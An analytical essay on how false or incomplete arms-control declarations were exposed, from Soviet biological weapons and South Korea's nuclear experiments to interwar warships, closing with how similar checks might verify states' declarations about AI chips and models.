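Gorbachev's case is less clear. Zaikov told him about the programme in a letter on 15 May 1990, but may have misled him about its purpose and size. Notes of their conversation before the letter would help show what Gorbachev knew, as would any order he gave afterwards for someone outside the military to check it. He discussed the subject privately with President George H. W. Bush at Camp David on 2 June, and by January 1991 he had at least agreed to let British and American experts visit the institutes.

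Boris Yeltsin had less excuse for believing the military, since he was already blaming it for the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He may still not have known what Russia's 1992 declaration left out, because the armed forces controlled much of the information. The documents Hoffman published stop in 1990, so they cannot show whether Yeltsin knew. Drafts of the 1992 form showing what officials removed, and at whose request, would be much better evidence.

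These documents do not mention the SS-23s either. If the Soviet Union transferred the missiles two years before it signed the INF Treaty, it did so in 1985, the year Gorbachev came to power, and a predecessor may have approved the transfer. A 1987 negotiating brief that mentioned the transfers would show that someone had told the negotiators. The *Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* at the Hoover Institution (which spells his name differently) are a sensible place to look for one, since the Institution's description lists material on arms limitation talks.

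### South Korea's undeclared experiments

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) had secretly enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. The government said it had learned of the work only in June 2004. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), about 14 scientists took part, and South Korea said that only KAERI's president had authorised it.

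The agency's investigation also covered older experiments.

| Undeclared work | Date | Amount | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–81 | 700 g of uranium oxide used, barely enriched | IAEA enquiry based on open sources |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | About 0.7 g of plutonium in the irradiated fuel | Swipe samples |
| Making uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kg | IAEA inspections in 2004 |
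| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 200 mg, enriched to 10.2% on average and up to 77% | South Korea's admission |

The laser experiments produced only about 20 mg of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb.

Kang, Suzuki and Hayes argue in *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* (2004) that KAERI hid the laser work from the science ministry, which was responsible for reporting it to the IAEA. The scientists confessed in late June 2004, four months after South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect. The protocol made it likely that inspectors would take swipe samples at the institute, and KAERI feared the results would expose the experiments.

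The government's conduct raises some doubt about how much it knew. It refused IAEA requests to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. When it admitted inspectors in March 2004, it did not let them take samples, and it continued to say that the laser programme used no nuclear material. Although the first two requests were for voluntary visits and the ministry may simply have been repeating what KAERI told it, a government that knew about the experiments would have behaved the same way.

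The plutonium experiment is harder to excuse as ignorance. South Korea had told the IAEA in the early 1980s that it had irradiated a small fuel assembly, but in 1983 it contradicted this by reporting that it had discarded the same assembly unirradiated. The IAEA found traces of plutonium in samples in 1997 and asked about them in December 1999, but South Korea admitted the experiment only in March 2004. Kang and colleagues think that the ministry did not know about the experiment until 2003, but from 1999 the government at least had reason to question KAERI's scientists.

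The government was probably unaware of the laser experiments and slow to investigate the older ones. Its correspondence with KAERI before the refusals would be the best evidence. If officials asked whether the lasers had ever been used on uranium and KAERI said no, the scientists deceived them. If officials never asked, they made it easy for themselves to deny knowledge.

In November 2004 the IAEA's Board called South Korea's failure to report a matter of "serious concern", but noted that the quantities were not significant and welcomed the country's cooperation, according to the chair's conclusion (IAEA, 2004). The Board did not find South Korea in non-compliance or refer it to the Security Council. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) contrasts this with the agency's long investigation of Iran, which had not enriched uranium to as high a level as South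 Korea had.

The comparison is partly fair, because both countries had hidden enrichment and plutonium work, and South Korea's August declaration left out some of its uranium metal production. But Iran was building a plant for more than 50,000 centrifuges and kept changing its account. South Korea had made milligrams of enriched uranium and plutonium, and once it confessed, it gave inspectors access to people and places. It was reasonable to treat South Korea more mildly, but that could have been done even with a formal finding of non-compliance.

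### Albania's forgotten stockpile

Albania ratified the CWC in 1994 but did not declare its chemical weapons until March 2003. According to the Arms Control Association, the government said it had found them while searching for weapons caches left by the former communist regime. The regime is thought to have imported the chemicals in the 1980s, and photographs taken by US Senator Richard Lugar's office show Chinese labels on the canisters.

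Albania's stockpile was small, but it weighed more than ten times as much as the mustard that Libya left out of its declaration. OPCW's *Albania the First Country to Destroy All Its Chemical Weapons* (2007) gives the total as 16,678 kg, including mustard and lewisite, and confirms that Albania had destroyed all of it by July 2007.

Albania's new government could plausibly have missed a few sheds full of canisters that a secretive dictatorship had bought. Its declaration was due in late May 1997, a month after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. That spring, an armed uprising had cost the government control of much of the country and looters had emptied army depots, so most defence ministries would have struggled to produce a reliable inventory.

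Foreign news organisations were reporting on chemical weapons in Albania in April 1997, almost six years before Albania declared them. Someone in the army evidently knew about the weapons, and the reports gave officials in Tirana a reason to check. It is therefore more plausible that the government did not know exactly what it had than that it had never heard of the weapons. Guard rosters for the depots or defence ministers' handover notes could show whether officials had forgotten the stockpile or were waiting for a convenient time to declare it.

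A new government inherits the duty to declare such weapons, regardless of who bought them. The Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, made the same point about the munitions found in Syria in 2026.

### What a sincere promise is worth

Suppose a president honestly wants to declare everything and asks ten organisations for their records. Each has a 90 per cent chance of reporting everything, and their decisions are independent. The chance that the combined declaration is complete is

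0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about one in three. The president's sincerity does not change the result. Foreign governments also learn little from hearing her promise that the declaration is complete, because she would say so with equal conviction whether her officials had told her the truth or deceived her. Her promise becomes better evidence if she can show how she checked.

Leaders can check a declaration by ordering an internal audit from people who do not answer to the organisations under suspicion. These auditors can compare purchases with stocks, interview junior staff separately and take samples without warning. Shevardnadze's enquiry had none of these safeguards, since the officials who drafted his answer met in Zaikov's office.

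An audit can also lead people to confess before they are caught. Imagine a scientist who would get two years in prison for confessing to an undeclared experiment and ten for being caught. If she has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, she can expect an average of one year in prison for staying silent, so she keeps quiet. If an audit raises that chance to 50 per cent, the average rises to five years and confessing becomes the better choice. KAERI's scientists seem to have made a similar calculation once they expected inspectors to take samples.

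An amnesty instead reduces the penalty for confessing. If the scientist would serve only six months, she has reason to come forward even if her risk of being caught is only 10 per cent. But she has to believe the offer, and Taha's staff would probably not have trusted Saddam to forgive them for storing anthrax near his palace.

Neither measure can restore lost evidence. South Korean officials said that no operating records remained from the plutonium experiment. They had dismantled the uranium metal laboratories in 1994, so the IAEA could not confirm how much metal the scientists had made, even with South Korea's cooperation. If the leader ordered the concealment, auditors who report to the leader will not help foreign inspectors.

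A domestic amnesty also does not protect the state from foreign punishment. If Taha's staff had confessed to Saddam in January 2003, he would have had to decide whether to tell the inspectors that the declaration Iraq had submitted a month earlier gave a false account of its anthrax. Braut-Hegghammer describes Iraqi officials arguing in those months about what to disclose, when any new admission could strengthen the case for war.

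## What exposed false declarations, and how long did it take?

The table shows how long it took to expose thirteen accounts that were false, incomplete or missing. The last column counts the years from each account to the "decisive evidence", which means evidence that left an informed outsider little reason to believe the account. The Soviet biological weapons row counts instead from when Moscow joined the treaty banning them, and the 9M729 row counts from the missile's first flight tests.

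| Case | Account | First serious doubt | Decisive evidence | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | April 1991 | Defector, by June 1991 | Inspectors' photographs, June 1991 | Under 1 |
| Iran, P-2 centrifuge | October 2003 | IAEA enquiries abroad, January 2004 | Iran's admission, by February 2004 | Under 1 |
| North Korea, plutonium | May 1992 | IAEA samples, July 1992 | IAEA samples, by early 1993 | Under 1 |
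| Soviet SS-23 missiles | December 1987 | East Germany's disclosure, March 1990 | The same | 2 |
| Iraq, biological weapons | 1991 | UNSCOM staff, by 1994 | Trade records, by April 1995 | 4 |
| Albania, chemical weapons | Due May 1997 | Press reports, April 1997 | Albania's own declaration, March 2003 | 6 |
| Russia, 9M729 missile | 2008 | American intelligence, by late 2011 | American intelligence, by July 2014 | 6 |
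| Libya, filled munitions | March 2004 | Patrols after Gaddafi's fall, 2011 | OPCW inspection, January 2012 | 8 |
| Iran, uranium import | 1991 | Exiles' report on Natanz, August 2002 | Supplier's confirmation, by early 2003 | 12 |
| Syria, chemical weapons | 2013 | OPCW assessment team, from 2014 | Weapons found after Assad's fall, May 2026 | 13 |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | Anthrax outbreak, 1979 | Defector, October 1989 | 14 |
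| Russia, Novichoks | March 1998 | Chemist's articles, 1991–92 | Salisbury poisoning, 2018 | 20 |
| South Korea, plutonium | 1983 | IAEA samples, 1997 | South Korea's admission, March 2004 | 21 |

Some of these entries are debatable. The Syrian row would show four years if the 2017 match between sarin samples and Syria's declared ingredients were considered decisive. The Salisbury evidence depends on Britain having identified the attackers correctly, which it very probably did. The United States has not published its main evidence on the 9M729. Moscow probably had no duty to declare the SS-23s.

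The median time to exposure is six years. In the three quickest cases, inspectors were already working in the country and had evidence that its government did not expect them to have. Iraq did not know what the defector had said, North Korea did not know what swipe samples could reveal, and Iran had not allowed for what inspectors were learning in Libya.

The slow exposures had two causes. For Libya's shells, Iran's uranium and South Korea's plutonium, most of the time passed before anyone outside the country seriously suspected anything. Other governments had suspected the Soviet and Russian programmes for years, and the OPCW had doubted Syria's declaration almost from the start, but they could not get to the evidence.

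### Finding the place and proving the case

Satellites can photograph a country without its permission, and dated pictures can show what has changed. Satellites work best on large structures with a recognisable purpose. Brookings (2016) describes how an American satellite spotted the reactor at Yongbyon, and a retired analyst writing for the CIA says the agency recognised in 1984, during construction, how much plutonium it might produce. A fermenter fits in an ordinary shed, so a satellite is much less likely to reveal a biological weapons plant. Even a clear photograph of a large building may not show what the building is for.

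Intercepted messages can reveal a purpose that photographs don't show. In a 2003 internal newsletter published by The Intercept, the US National Security Agency claimed that intercepts were the "ONLY source" of information on North Korea's secret enrichment programme. If so, this was a rare exposure by a single source. But the agency was praising its own work, and it also credited other agencies with technical information and searches of satellite images. Outsiders got much better evidence in 2010, when North Korea showed its centrifuges to visitors.

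Defectors can explain what a building is for and who gave the orders, but they usually know only their own part of a programme. They may also exaggerate to please their hosts or sell a book. Their stories are easier to check when they include names and addresses.

Trade records are useful because the buyer cannot alter the seller's copy. They can show that Iraq imported growth media, but not what happened to the media afterwards. They omit anything a state makes itself or smuggles, and they can make an ordinary purchase look suspicious, as with Iraq's aluminium tubes.

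Inspectors can measure equipment, read logbooks and question staff. Their visits can also create false confidence, because inspectors may misunderstand what they see (as at al Hakam in 1994) or visit only the buildings on a list. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* says that annual inspections of Iraq's declared facilities had left its nuclear weapons programme "virtually undetected".

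Physical samples are harder to dispute because a laboratory can identify a substance and sometimes date it, and other laboratories can repeat the test. But a particle does not show how much material there was or who brought it. The highly enriched uranium particles found in Iran, for example, had probably arrived on second-hand equipment. Sampling also provides no information about rooms that nobody has swiped.

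A change of government can open archives and depots, and allow people to talk who were previously too frightened. It helped to expose the SS-23s, the Libyan shells and the Syrian bombs. However, inspectorates cannot plan for such a change, the new rulers may want to blame the old ones, and the old ones may have burned the files.

### When a second source helps

At least nine of the thirteen exposures combined two or more kinds of evidence. The SS-23s and Albania's stockpile became known mainly through the governments that held them. South Korea's plutonium was exposed by samples and a confession. Most of the evidence on the 9M729 is still secret.

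In most of the nine cases, investigators learned where to look from one source and what had happened there from another. The defector described Iraq's magnets, and inspectors photographed the trucks carrying them. The poisoning in Salisbury supported what Mirzayanov had published about Novichoks 26 years earlier.

A second source adds much less if it depends on the first. Suppose an observer thinks there is a one in five chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a building hides a weapons plant. A defector's report is five times as likely if the plant exists as if it does not, so it raises the odds to 5 to 4, or 56 per cent. If an analyst independently finds equally strong evidence in satellite photographs, the odds rise to 25 to 4, or 86 per cent. But if she called the building a weapons plant because she had read the defector's report, the probability should stay at 56 per cent. Curveball's story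 about mobile laboratories may have misled UNMOVIC in this way.

### Warships that weighed too much

Between the world wars, the major naval powers limited their fleets without inspectors. A study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) found no sign that the negotiators had considered a control agency. They relied on each other's good faith and on naval attachés, the officers posted to their embassies. From 1936 a new treaty also required each government to report the tonnage, armament and speed of a new ship at least four months before laying its keel.

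The limits applied to standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel. Italy's official figure for the cruiser Gorizia was 10,000 tons, the maximum for its class, but the ship displaced about 11,700. In 1936 it docked for repairs at Gibraltar, a British base. A floating ship displaces its own weight of water, so anyone who can measure the hull below the waterline can work out the weight. The docking gave the British a chance to discover the excess. Eger (2021) says in a naval history blog post, *Warship Wednesday, July 21, 2021*, that the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, never raised the excess with Rome.

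Germany cheated by a larger margin. Its agreements with Britain limited battleships to 35,000 tons, but according to NavWeaps, a naval history website, the Bismarck's standard displacement was 41,673 tons, 19 per cent over the limit. German naval officials had rejected every change that would have saved enough weight, such as thinner armour or smaller guns. They decided to deceive the British and Americans, and reported a draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline) of 7.9 metres when it was actually 8.7.

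Germany understated the Bismarck's draught, but not by enough to match the displacement it declared. The ship was 241.5 metres long at the waterline and 36 metres wide. Raising a rectangular barge of that size by 0.8 metres would reduce its displacement by about 7,000 tons. Because a warship tapers towards both ends, the reduction would be nearer two-thirds of that, or 4,700 tons. At the reported draught, a ship with the Bismarck's hull would therefore still have displaced about 37,000 tons. British and American naval constructors were sceptical of both the reported draught and the declared displacement when Germany launched the ship in February 1939, but they had no right to board and measure it.

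### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret reactor or reprocessing plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, north-west of Yongbyon. Either would have violated the 1994 Agreed Framework. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, satellite photographs had shown tunnels and pipelines at the site since 1989. The military construction crew that had built Yongbyon was working there, the spoil heaps suggested a very large cavern, and nearby dams could have supplied cooling water.

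FAS's *Kumchangni* cites South Korean reports of a cavern of 400,000 cubic metres, about the volume of a cube 74 metres on each side. That October, Kim Deog-ryong, a South Korean opposition politician, said the installations would eventually yield enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

The same month, Kenneth Quinones, a former State Department official, urged more caution in *North Korea's Underground Construction*. He pointed out that North Korea put all kinds of facilities underground, and said that the United States should inspect the site before drawing conclusions. His argument weakened the evidence considerably, because an army that digs tunnels everywhere will often have an experienced crew, a lot of spoil and a water supply at a site unrelated to plutonium.

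North Korea said it stored food there and first asked for $300 million to let the Americans in. It settled for food aid, which Washington insisted was purely humanitarian, and help with growing potatoes. A team of fourteen began its visit on 20 May 1999. According to the State Department's report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), the team measured and filmed all the underground areas at the main complex, crossing them several times by routes it chose. Almost all the tunnels were bare rock, and the team found no indication that anyone had ever installed equipment.

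American experts concluded that the tunnels were the wrong shape and size for a reactor like Yongbyon's and poorly suited to reprocessing, though substantial rebuilding could have changed that. Washington File's *Text* (2000) reported that a second team found the complex still empty in May 2000.

North Korea had two months between the access agreement and the visit to remove equipment, but it could not have turned a finished reactor hall back into bare rock. A North Korean major who had fled to China later claimed that the tunnels ventilated an underground uranium mill. The Nuclear Threat Initiative puts the mill about 30 km away, which would be remarkably far for a ventilation tunnel to run.

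Photographs showed suspicious construction at both Yongbyon and Kumchang-ri. Inspectors also had their own samples from Yongbyon, but no physical evidence supported the suspicion about Kumchang-ri. An inspection settled the question at Kumchang-ri, but it stayed open at Yongbyon because North Korea refused an inspection there.

### Why governments withhold intelligence

Inspectors often need information that only another government's spies have, but sharing it can reveal how it was collected. President Kennedy considerably damaged American sources and methods when he published spy-plane photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, according to Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*. A government that sees such a photograph can work out what the camera missed, and one that sees its own intercepted message can change its codes. If only three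 people knew about a secret laboratory, publishing its address could get one of them killed.

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal other states' violations but fear exposing how they learned of them. An international body can help if it can keep secrets. A few trusted officials can study the intelligence and use it to decide which building to visit or which supplier to question. If the inspectors find evidence of a violation, they can publish that without revealing the original source.

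Carnegie and Carson tested the argument with new data on intelligence disclosures and all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing supports their theory more directly. The fall in undeclared facilities is harder to interpret, because the IAEA gained other powers in the same decades and nobody can count the facilities that remain secret.

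If Britain had political reasons to keep quiet about the Gorizia, better protection would not have helped. Carnegie and Carson suggest two such reasons in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*. When a violation is publicised, other states learn that cheating is more common than they thought, and the cheat looks more threatening to its neighbours. Both effects can weaken the rules that publicity was supposed to defend, so governments that enforce those rules choose carefully which violations to reveal.

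That selectivity is also the main objection to sharing intelligence. Governments with large intelligence services can direct inspectors to their enemies and say nothing about their friends. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that protected sharing gives such governments leverage and conflicts with the openness expected of international organisations. In 2012 the Carnegie Endowment noted that many member states had been "out of the loop" as the IAEA moved towards what it called information-driven safeguards. A state can fairly complain if it is accused on the basis of documents it cannot see, even if the documents are genuine.

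Governments can also withhold information from inspectors until it is too late to examine a site intact. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria that was probably an undeclared reactor. Inspectors did not reach the site until the following year. Schulte writes in *Uncovering Syria's Covert Reactor* that this was their only visit, and that in August 2009 the IAEA still described its investigation as "severely impeded" by Syria. An earlier tip might have let inspectors ask to see the building while it was standing, though Syria could have refused.

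Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence carries risks for both sides but considers it critical to effective verification. He is right, provided that inspectors use intelligence to decide where to look and base their findings on evidence they have gathered or tested themselves. Inspectors can reduce the remaining bias in the choice of targets by taking information from several governments and buying their own satellite images, but poor countries will still rarely provide tips about powerful ones.

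### What the Additional Protocol changed

The IAEA's own powers also determine how much it depends on foreign intelligence. The failures in Iraq and North Korea showed that it was, in its own words, "not well-equipped" to find undeclared activities. At the end of 1993 it began a reform called Programme 93+2. Its existing powers covered some of the measures, but others needed a new legal agreement. In May 1997 the Board of Governors approved the model for that agreement, the Additional Protocol.

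A state with a protocol in force must report much more than its nuclear material. The IAEA's *Strengthening measures* lists research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit the places where companies make or import such equipment, take environmental samples beyond declared locations when they consider it necessary, and seek access to other places to resolve a question or inconsistency. They also receive multiple-entry visas, so a government cannot hold up a visit by delaying a visa.

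These powers would have mattered in several of the earlier cases. Iran's safeguards agreement did not generally require it to report a workshop making centrifuge parts, but the protocol would have. North Korea could have refused the first swipe samples, but a state with a protocol has agreed to such sampling in advance. The best evidence that the protocol works is that South Korea's laser scientists confessed soon after it took effect there.

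The Additional Protocol is voluntary. The 2010 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty called joining it "the sovereign decision of any state", as the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes. By March 2023, protocols were in force with 141 states and with Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Another 13 states had signed one but not brought it into force, and North Korea had never joined.

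Inspectors also still need a reason to visit a particular place, though the protocol gives them more records in which to find one. In its results for 2024, the IAEA was still checking for undeclared material in nearly half of the states with a protocol.

### The falsehoods that nobody found

The table includes only discovered omissions, so it cannot show how often inspectors or intelligence services succeed. The detection rate is the thirteen exposures divided by the total number of false accounts, including undiscovered ones. It would be 87 per cent if two false accounts remain undiscovered, 50 per cent if thirteen do, and 10 per cent if 117 do.

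The median of six years is also biased, and probably too short for false declarations in general, because the table leaves out those that have not been exposed. If a government has hidden a stockpile since 1995, the secret has lasted more than thirty years but does not appear in the table. The table also overrepresents governments that had powerful enemies or later fell. A stable and well-liked state could have kept a similar secret without attracting much attention.

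The 1968 study of interwar treaties shows how misleading such a sample can be. It found that treaties with elaborate inspection had more detected violations than those without, and attributed this to the victors having imposed the inspected treaties on unwilling states. That is probably part of the reason, but Allied inspectors were also searching Germany for forbidden weapons, while nobody had the right to weigh a foreign warship. The study judged that the naval treaties "appear to have been honored by their signatories" and rejected the charge that Germany had built oversized battleships. The displacement figures for the Gorizia and the Bismarck contradict these conclusions.

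The IAEA can calculate its chance of noticing a shortage of declared material, but not its chance of finding a secret plant. *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, by Roberts, recommends clearer performance metrics for the agency.

Statisticians sometimes estimate the size of a hidden population by comparing two searches. Suppose inspectors find six secret sites and a foreign intelligence service finds six, with three sites on both lists. The service found half of the inspectors' sites, so if it also found half of all sites, there are twelve in total. The two lists together contain nine, which leaves three undiscovered. This method works only if the searches are independent, and intelligence sharing makes them less so. It also assumes that all sites are equally easy to find, but a small laboratory with no foreign suppliers and no defectors might escape both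 searches.

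## Which of these checks would work on national reports about artificial intelligence?

No treaty yet requires a state to declare its AI chips, its models or the military systems that use them. Governments therefore choose what to tell one another about AI, and no outside body has the right or the means to check it. If states did agree to make declarations, inspectors could probably check those about hardware fairly well, but they would have much more trouble checking what the hardware is for.

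### What states now tell one another

In November 2024 China and the United States agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The White House's summary at the time described a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which would still let software sort radar data or suggest targets. Neither government promised to report on its compliance.

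At a summit in September 2026, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that they had not specified which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

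An incident notice is much less informative than an inventory. If China receives no notices from the United States for a year, there may have been no incidents, or American officials may have missed incidents or not reported them.

The UN General Assembly went further in a 2025 resolution that called for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, and six of the nine countries believed to have nuclear weapons voted against it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* also records a vote of 167 to 5 for informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI, where states can share their views but need not list any systems. The United States and Russia opposed both resolutions.

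Little changed in 2026. That October, American delegates said the UN was the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence" in the military domain, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. In November, a UN committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI that excludes military uses (Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026)). The same month, members of a treaty on conventional weapons gave themselves two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)).

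Some companies already have stricter duties to governments than governments have to each other. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, although the act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says the American-Chinese channel would need both governments to make large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). A national report compiled from company reports would omit anything the companies left out, as well as anything the government left out.

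### A balance sheet for chips

Specialised chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium among the things a state might declare about AI, because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-speed memory and one Dutch firm makes the essential lithography machines. A buyer cannot alter these companies' records.

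Koopmanschap and Barten, using data from the research group Epoch AI, report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. They think much of the remainder could be traced too, which would leave around a million with no known owner. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI had matched only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, though it had looked only for large sites.

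Inspectors could test a national declaration with the same kind of material balance that they use for nuclear material:

unaccounted for = supplied − declared − lost − exported

Here is an example with invented figures.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Supplied by domestic and foreign makers | 500,000 |
| Declared in the state's data centres | −450,000 |
| Lost, broken or scrapped | −20,000 |
| Exported | −10,000 |
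| Unaccounted for | 20,000 |

In April 2025 Konstantin Pilz and co-authors estimated that a leading AI supercomputer with 200,000 chips needed about 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip. At that rate the missing chips would need

20,000 × 1.5 kW = 30 MW

Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kW per chip, which gives 20 MW. By either figure, a single site with all the missing chips would draw more than the 10 MW at which they consider satellite detection reliable.

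Analysts can recognise a data centre in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre may occupy only about 2,000 square metres, and very few buildings that small have rows of cooling towers. A 1 MW site can use the sort of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all those below, but Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their threshold rests on this single analysis. They could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state were trying to hide them.

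Electricity records have a similar weakness. A utility can easily notice a steady load of 30 MW, but the load could equally come from a paper mill, a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. Inspectors could use the record to decide which site to visit.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them, so the balance has no weighing error. But the entry for losses is as vulnerable as the figures for plutonium waste. If the state in the example claimed to have scrapped 40,000 chips, its balance would close. Iran used this kind of false loss to hide uranium experiments in its accounts. Inspectors would therefore want to see the broken chips or at least a sample of their serial numbers. Smuggled chips would be missing from the supply figure, and chips in a warehouse would use no power.

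Even a perfect chip balance shows only that the chips exist and where they are. The 20,000 missing chips might be training a weapons system, or a company might have resold them without telling anyone. The 450,000 declared chips might also be doing prohibited military work without changing the balance.

### Why models leave less to find

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Training it may have taken a huge building full of chips, but a copy can leave the building without changing anything a satellite could see.

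At Yongbyon, americium showed when North Korea had purified its plutonium, but an AI model's file contains no comparable evidence of when the model was made. A copy of a model is identical to the original, and its owner can change the date on the file. Inspectors could learn something from training records or the model's behaviour, but only if someone gave them access.

Software changes create the same problem as the missile canister that Russia displayed in 2019. An update could let a drone fire without its operator's approval, and the drone would look the same as before. A state could truthfully declare the drone and demonstrate the version that requires approval, then install the other version after the inspectors left.

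Armed forces can also use an ordinary data centre, including one in another country. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Such a rule is needed because a chip's location does not reveal who is using it.

The table applies the means that exposed false weapons declarations to AI.

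| Means of exposure | What it could show about AI | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power records | Large data centres | Small sites, and the work done at any site |
| Suppliers' records | Chips sold and their first buyers | Resale, smuggling and later use |
| Physical samples | Very little | Models and software |
| Inspectors' visits | Chips at listed sites, and perhaps their use | Sites missing from the list |
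| Staff who come forward | The purpose of a project and who ordered it | Projects with a few loyal staff |
| Intercepted messages | Plans and orders | Anything people discuss only in person |
| A change of government | Archives and willing witnesses | Deleted files |

Insiders become more important when there is so little physical evidence. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of telling an outsider, and their decisions are independent. With 300 people, the chance that at least one talks is

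1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If each person who knows about a secret project independently has a 1 per cent chance of disclosing it, the chance that at least one of 20 people will do so is only 18 per cent. Training a leading model takes a large organisation, but adapting an existing one for military use may take only a small team with security clearances, who could go to prison for talking. An insider's account is also hard to confirm without documents, because investigators cannot dig up a deleted model as UNSCOM dug up missile engines in Iraq.

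Intelligence services could steal those documents or intercept orders. They would then face the old problem of persuading others without revealing their source. A stolen file also proves less to outsiders than a photograph of a reactor, because the accused government can call it a forgery and there may be no building to inspect.

### What researchers propose

The most detailed proposals start by requiring declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring organisations to report the large clusters of chips they own and how they use them. Inspectors would then check that the declared uses were accurate and allowed, that the declared clusters had no other large uses, and that nobody had a hidden cluster.

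Checking reports about known data centres tests whether a declaration is correct, and searching for hidden ones tests whether it is complete. Baker and colleagues point out that a government that wanted to cheat would choose the method inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching a false report about a known data centre but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden one, the government would build a hidden one.

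Researchers have proposed six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips to record what they do. Two more use external devices, either to tap the data passing between chips or to measure things such as power use. Inspectors could use power readings to estimate how much computing a cluster had done and compare this with the declared work. They could also rerun parts of that work to check that the results match. The remaining three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

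Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts, and found plausible answers to every technical problem they identified. But many of the necessary devices do not exist yet, and Baker's team expects that states could probably get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work. The paper by Baker and colleagues had not been formally peer reviewed.

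The proposal by Baker and colleagues covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, such as training a leading model or running one for millions of users. It would leave out much military AI, and they acknowledge that small systems may often be enough for narrow military applications. A model that recognises tanks in drone footage is one example.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals, including *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Ben Harack and co-authors. They classify that report as proposing on-site inspectors, cameras, monitoring devices, inspections of chip factories, a register of chip locations and checks on power use. The eight sets, they find, deal more with controlling known chips than with finding hidden ones. They consider hidden computing capacity the problem most likely to defeat an agreement as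 violations come to require less computing. Their analysis leaves out legal and commercial obstacles and does not explain how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement.

Other proposals are more tentative. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that political leaders strongly support cooperation, a strong assumption given the votes at the UN. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including methods for finding covert projects, but ranks them by informal judgement.

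Export controls may provide the first real test of such checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests asking buyers at short notice to return randomly chosen chips. If a buyer had diverted 500 of 10,000 chips, a request for 60 would include at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time. This method checks a list of chips efficiently, but it cannot find chips that were never on the list.

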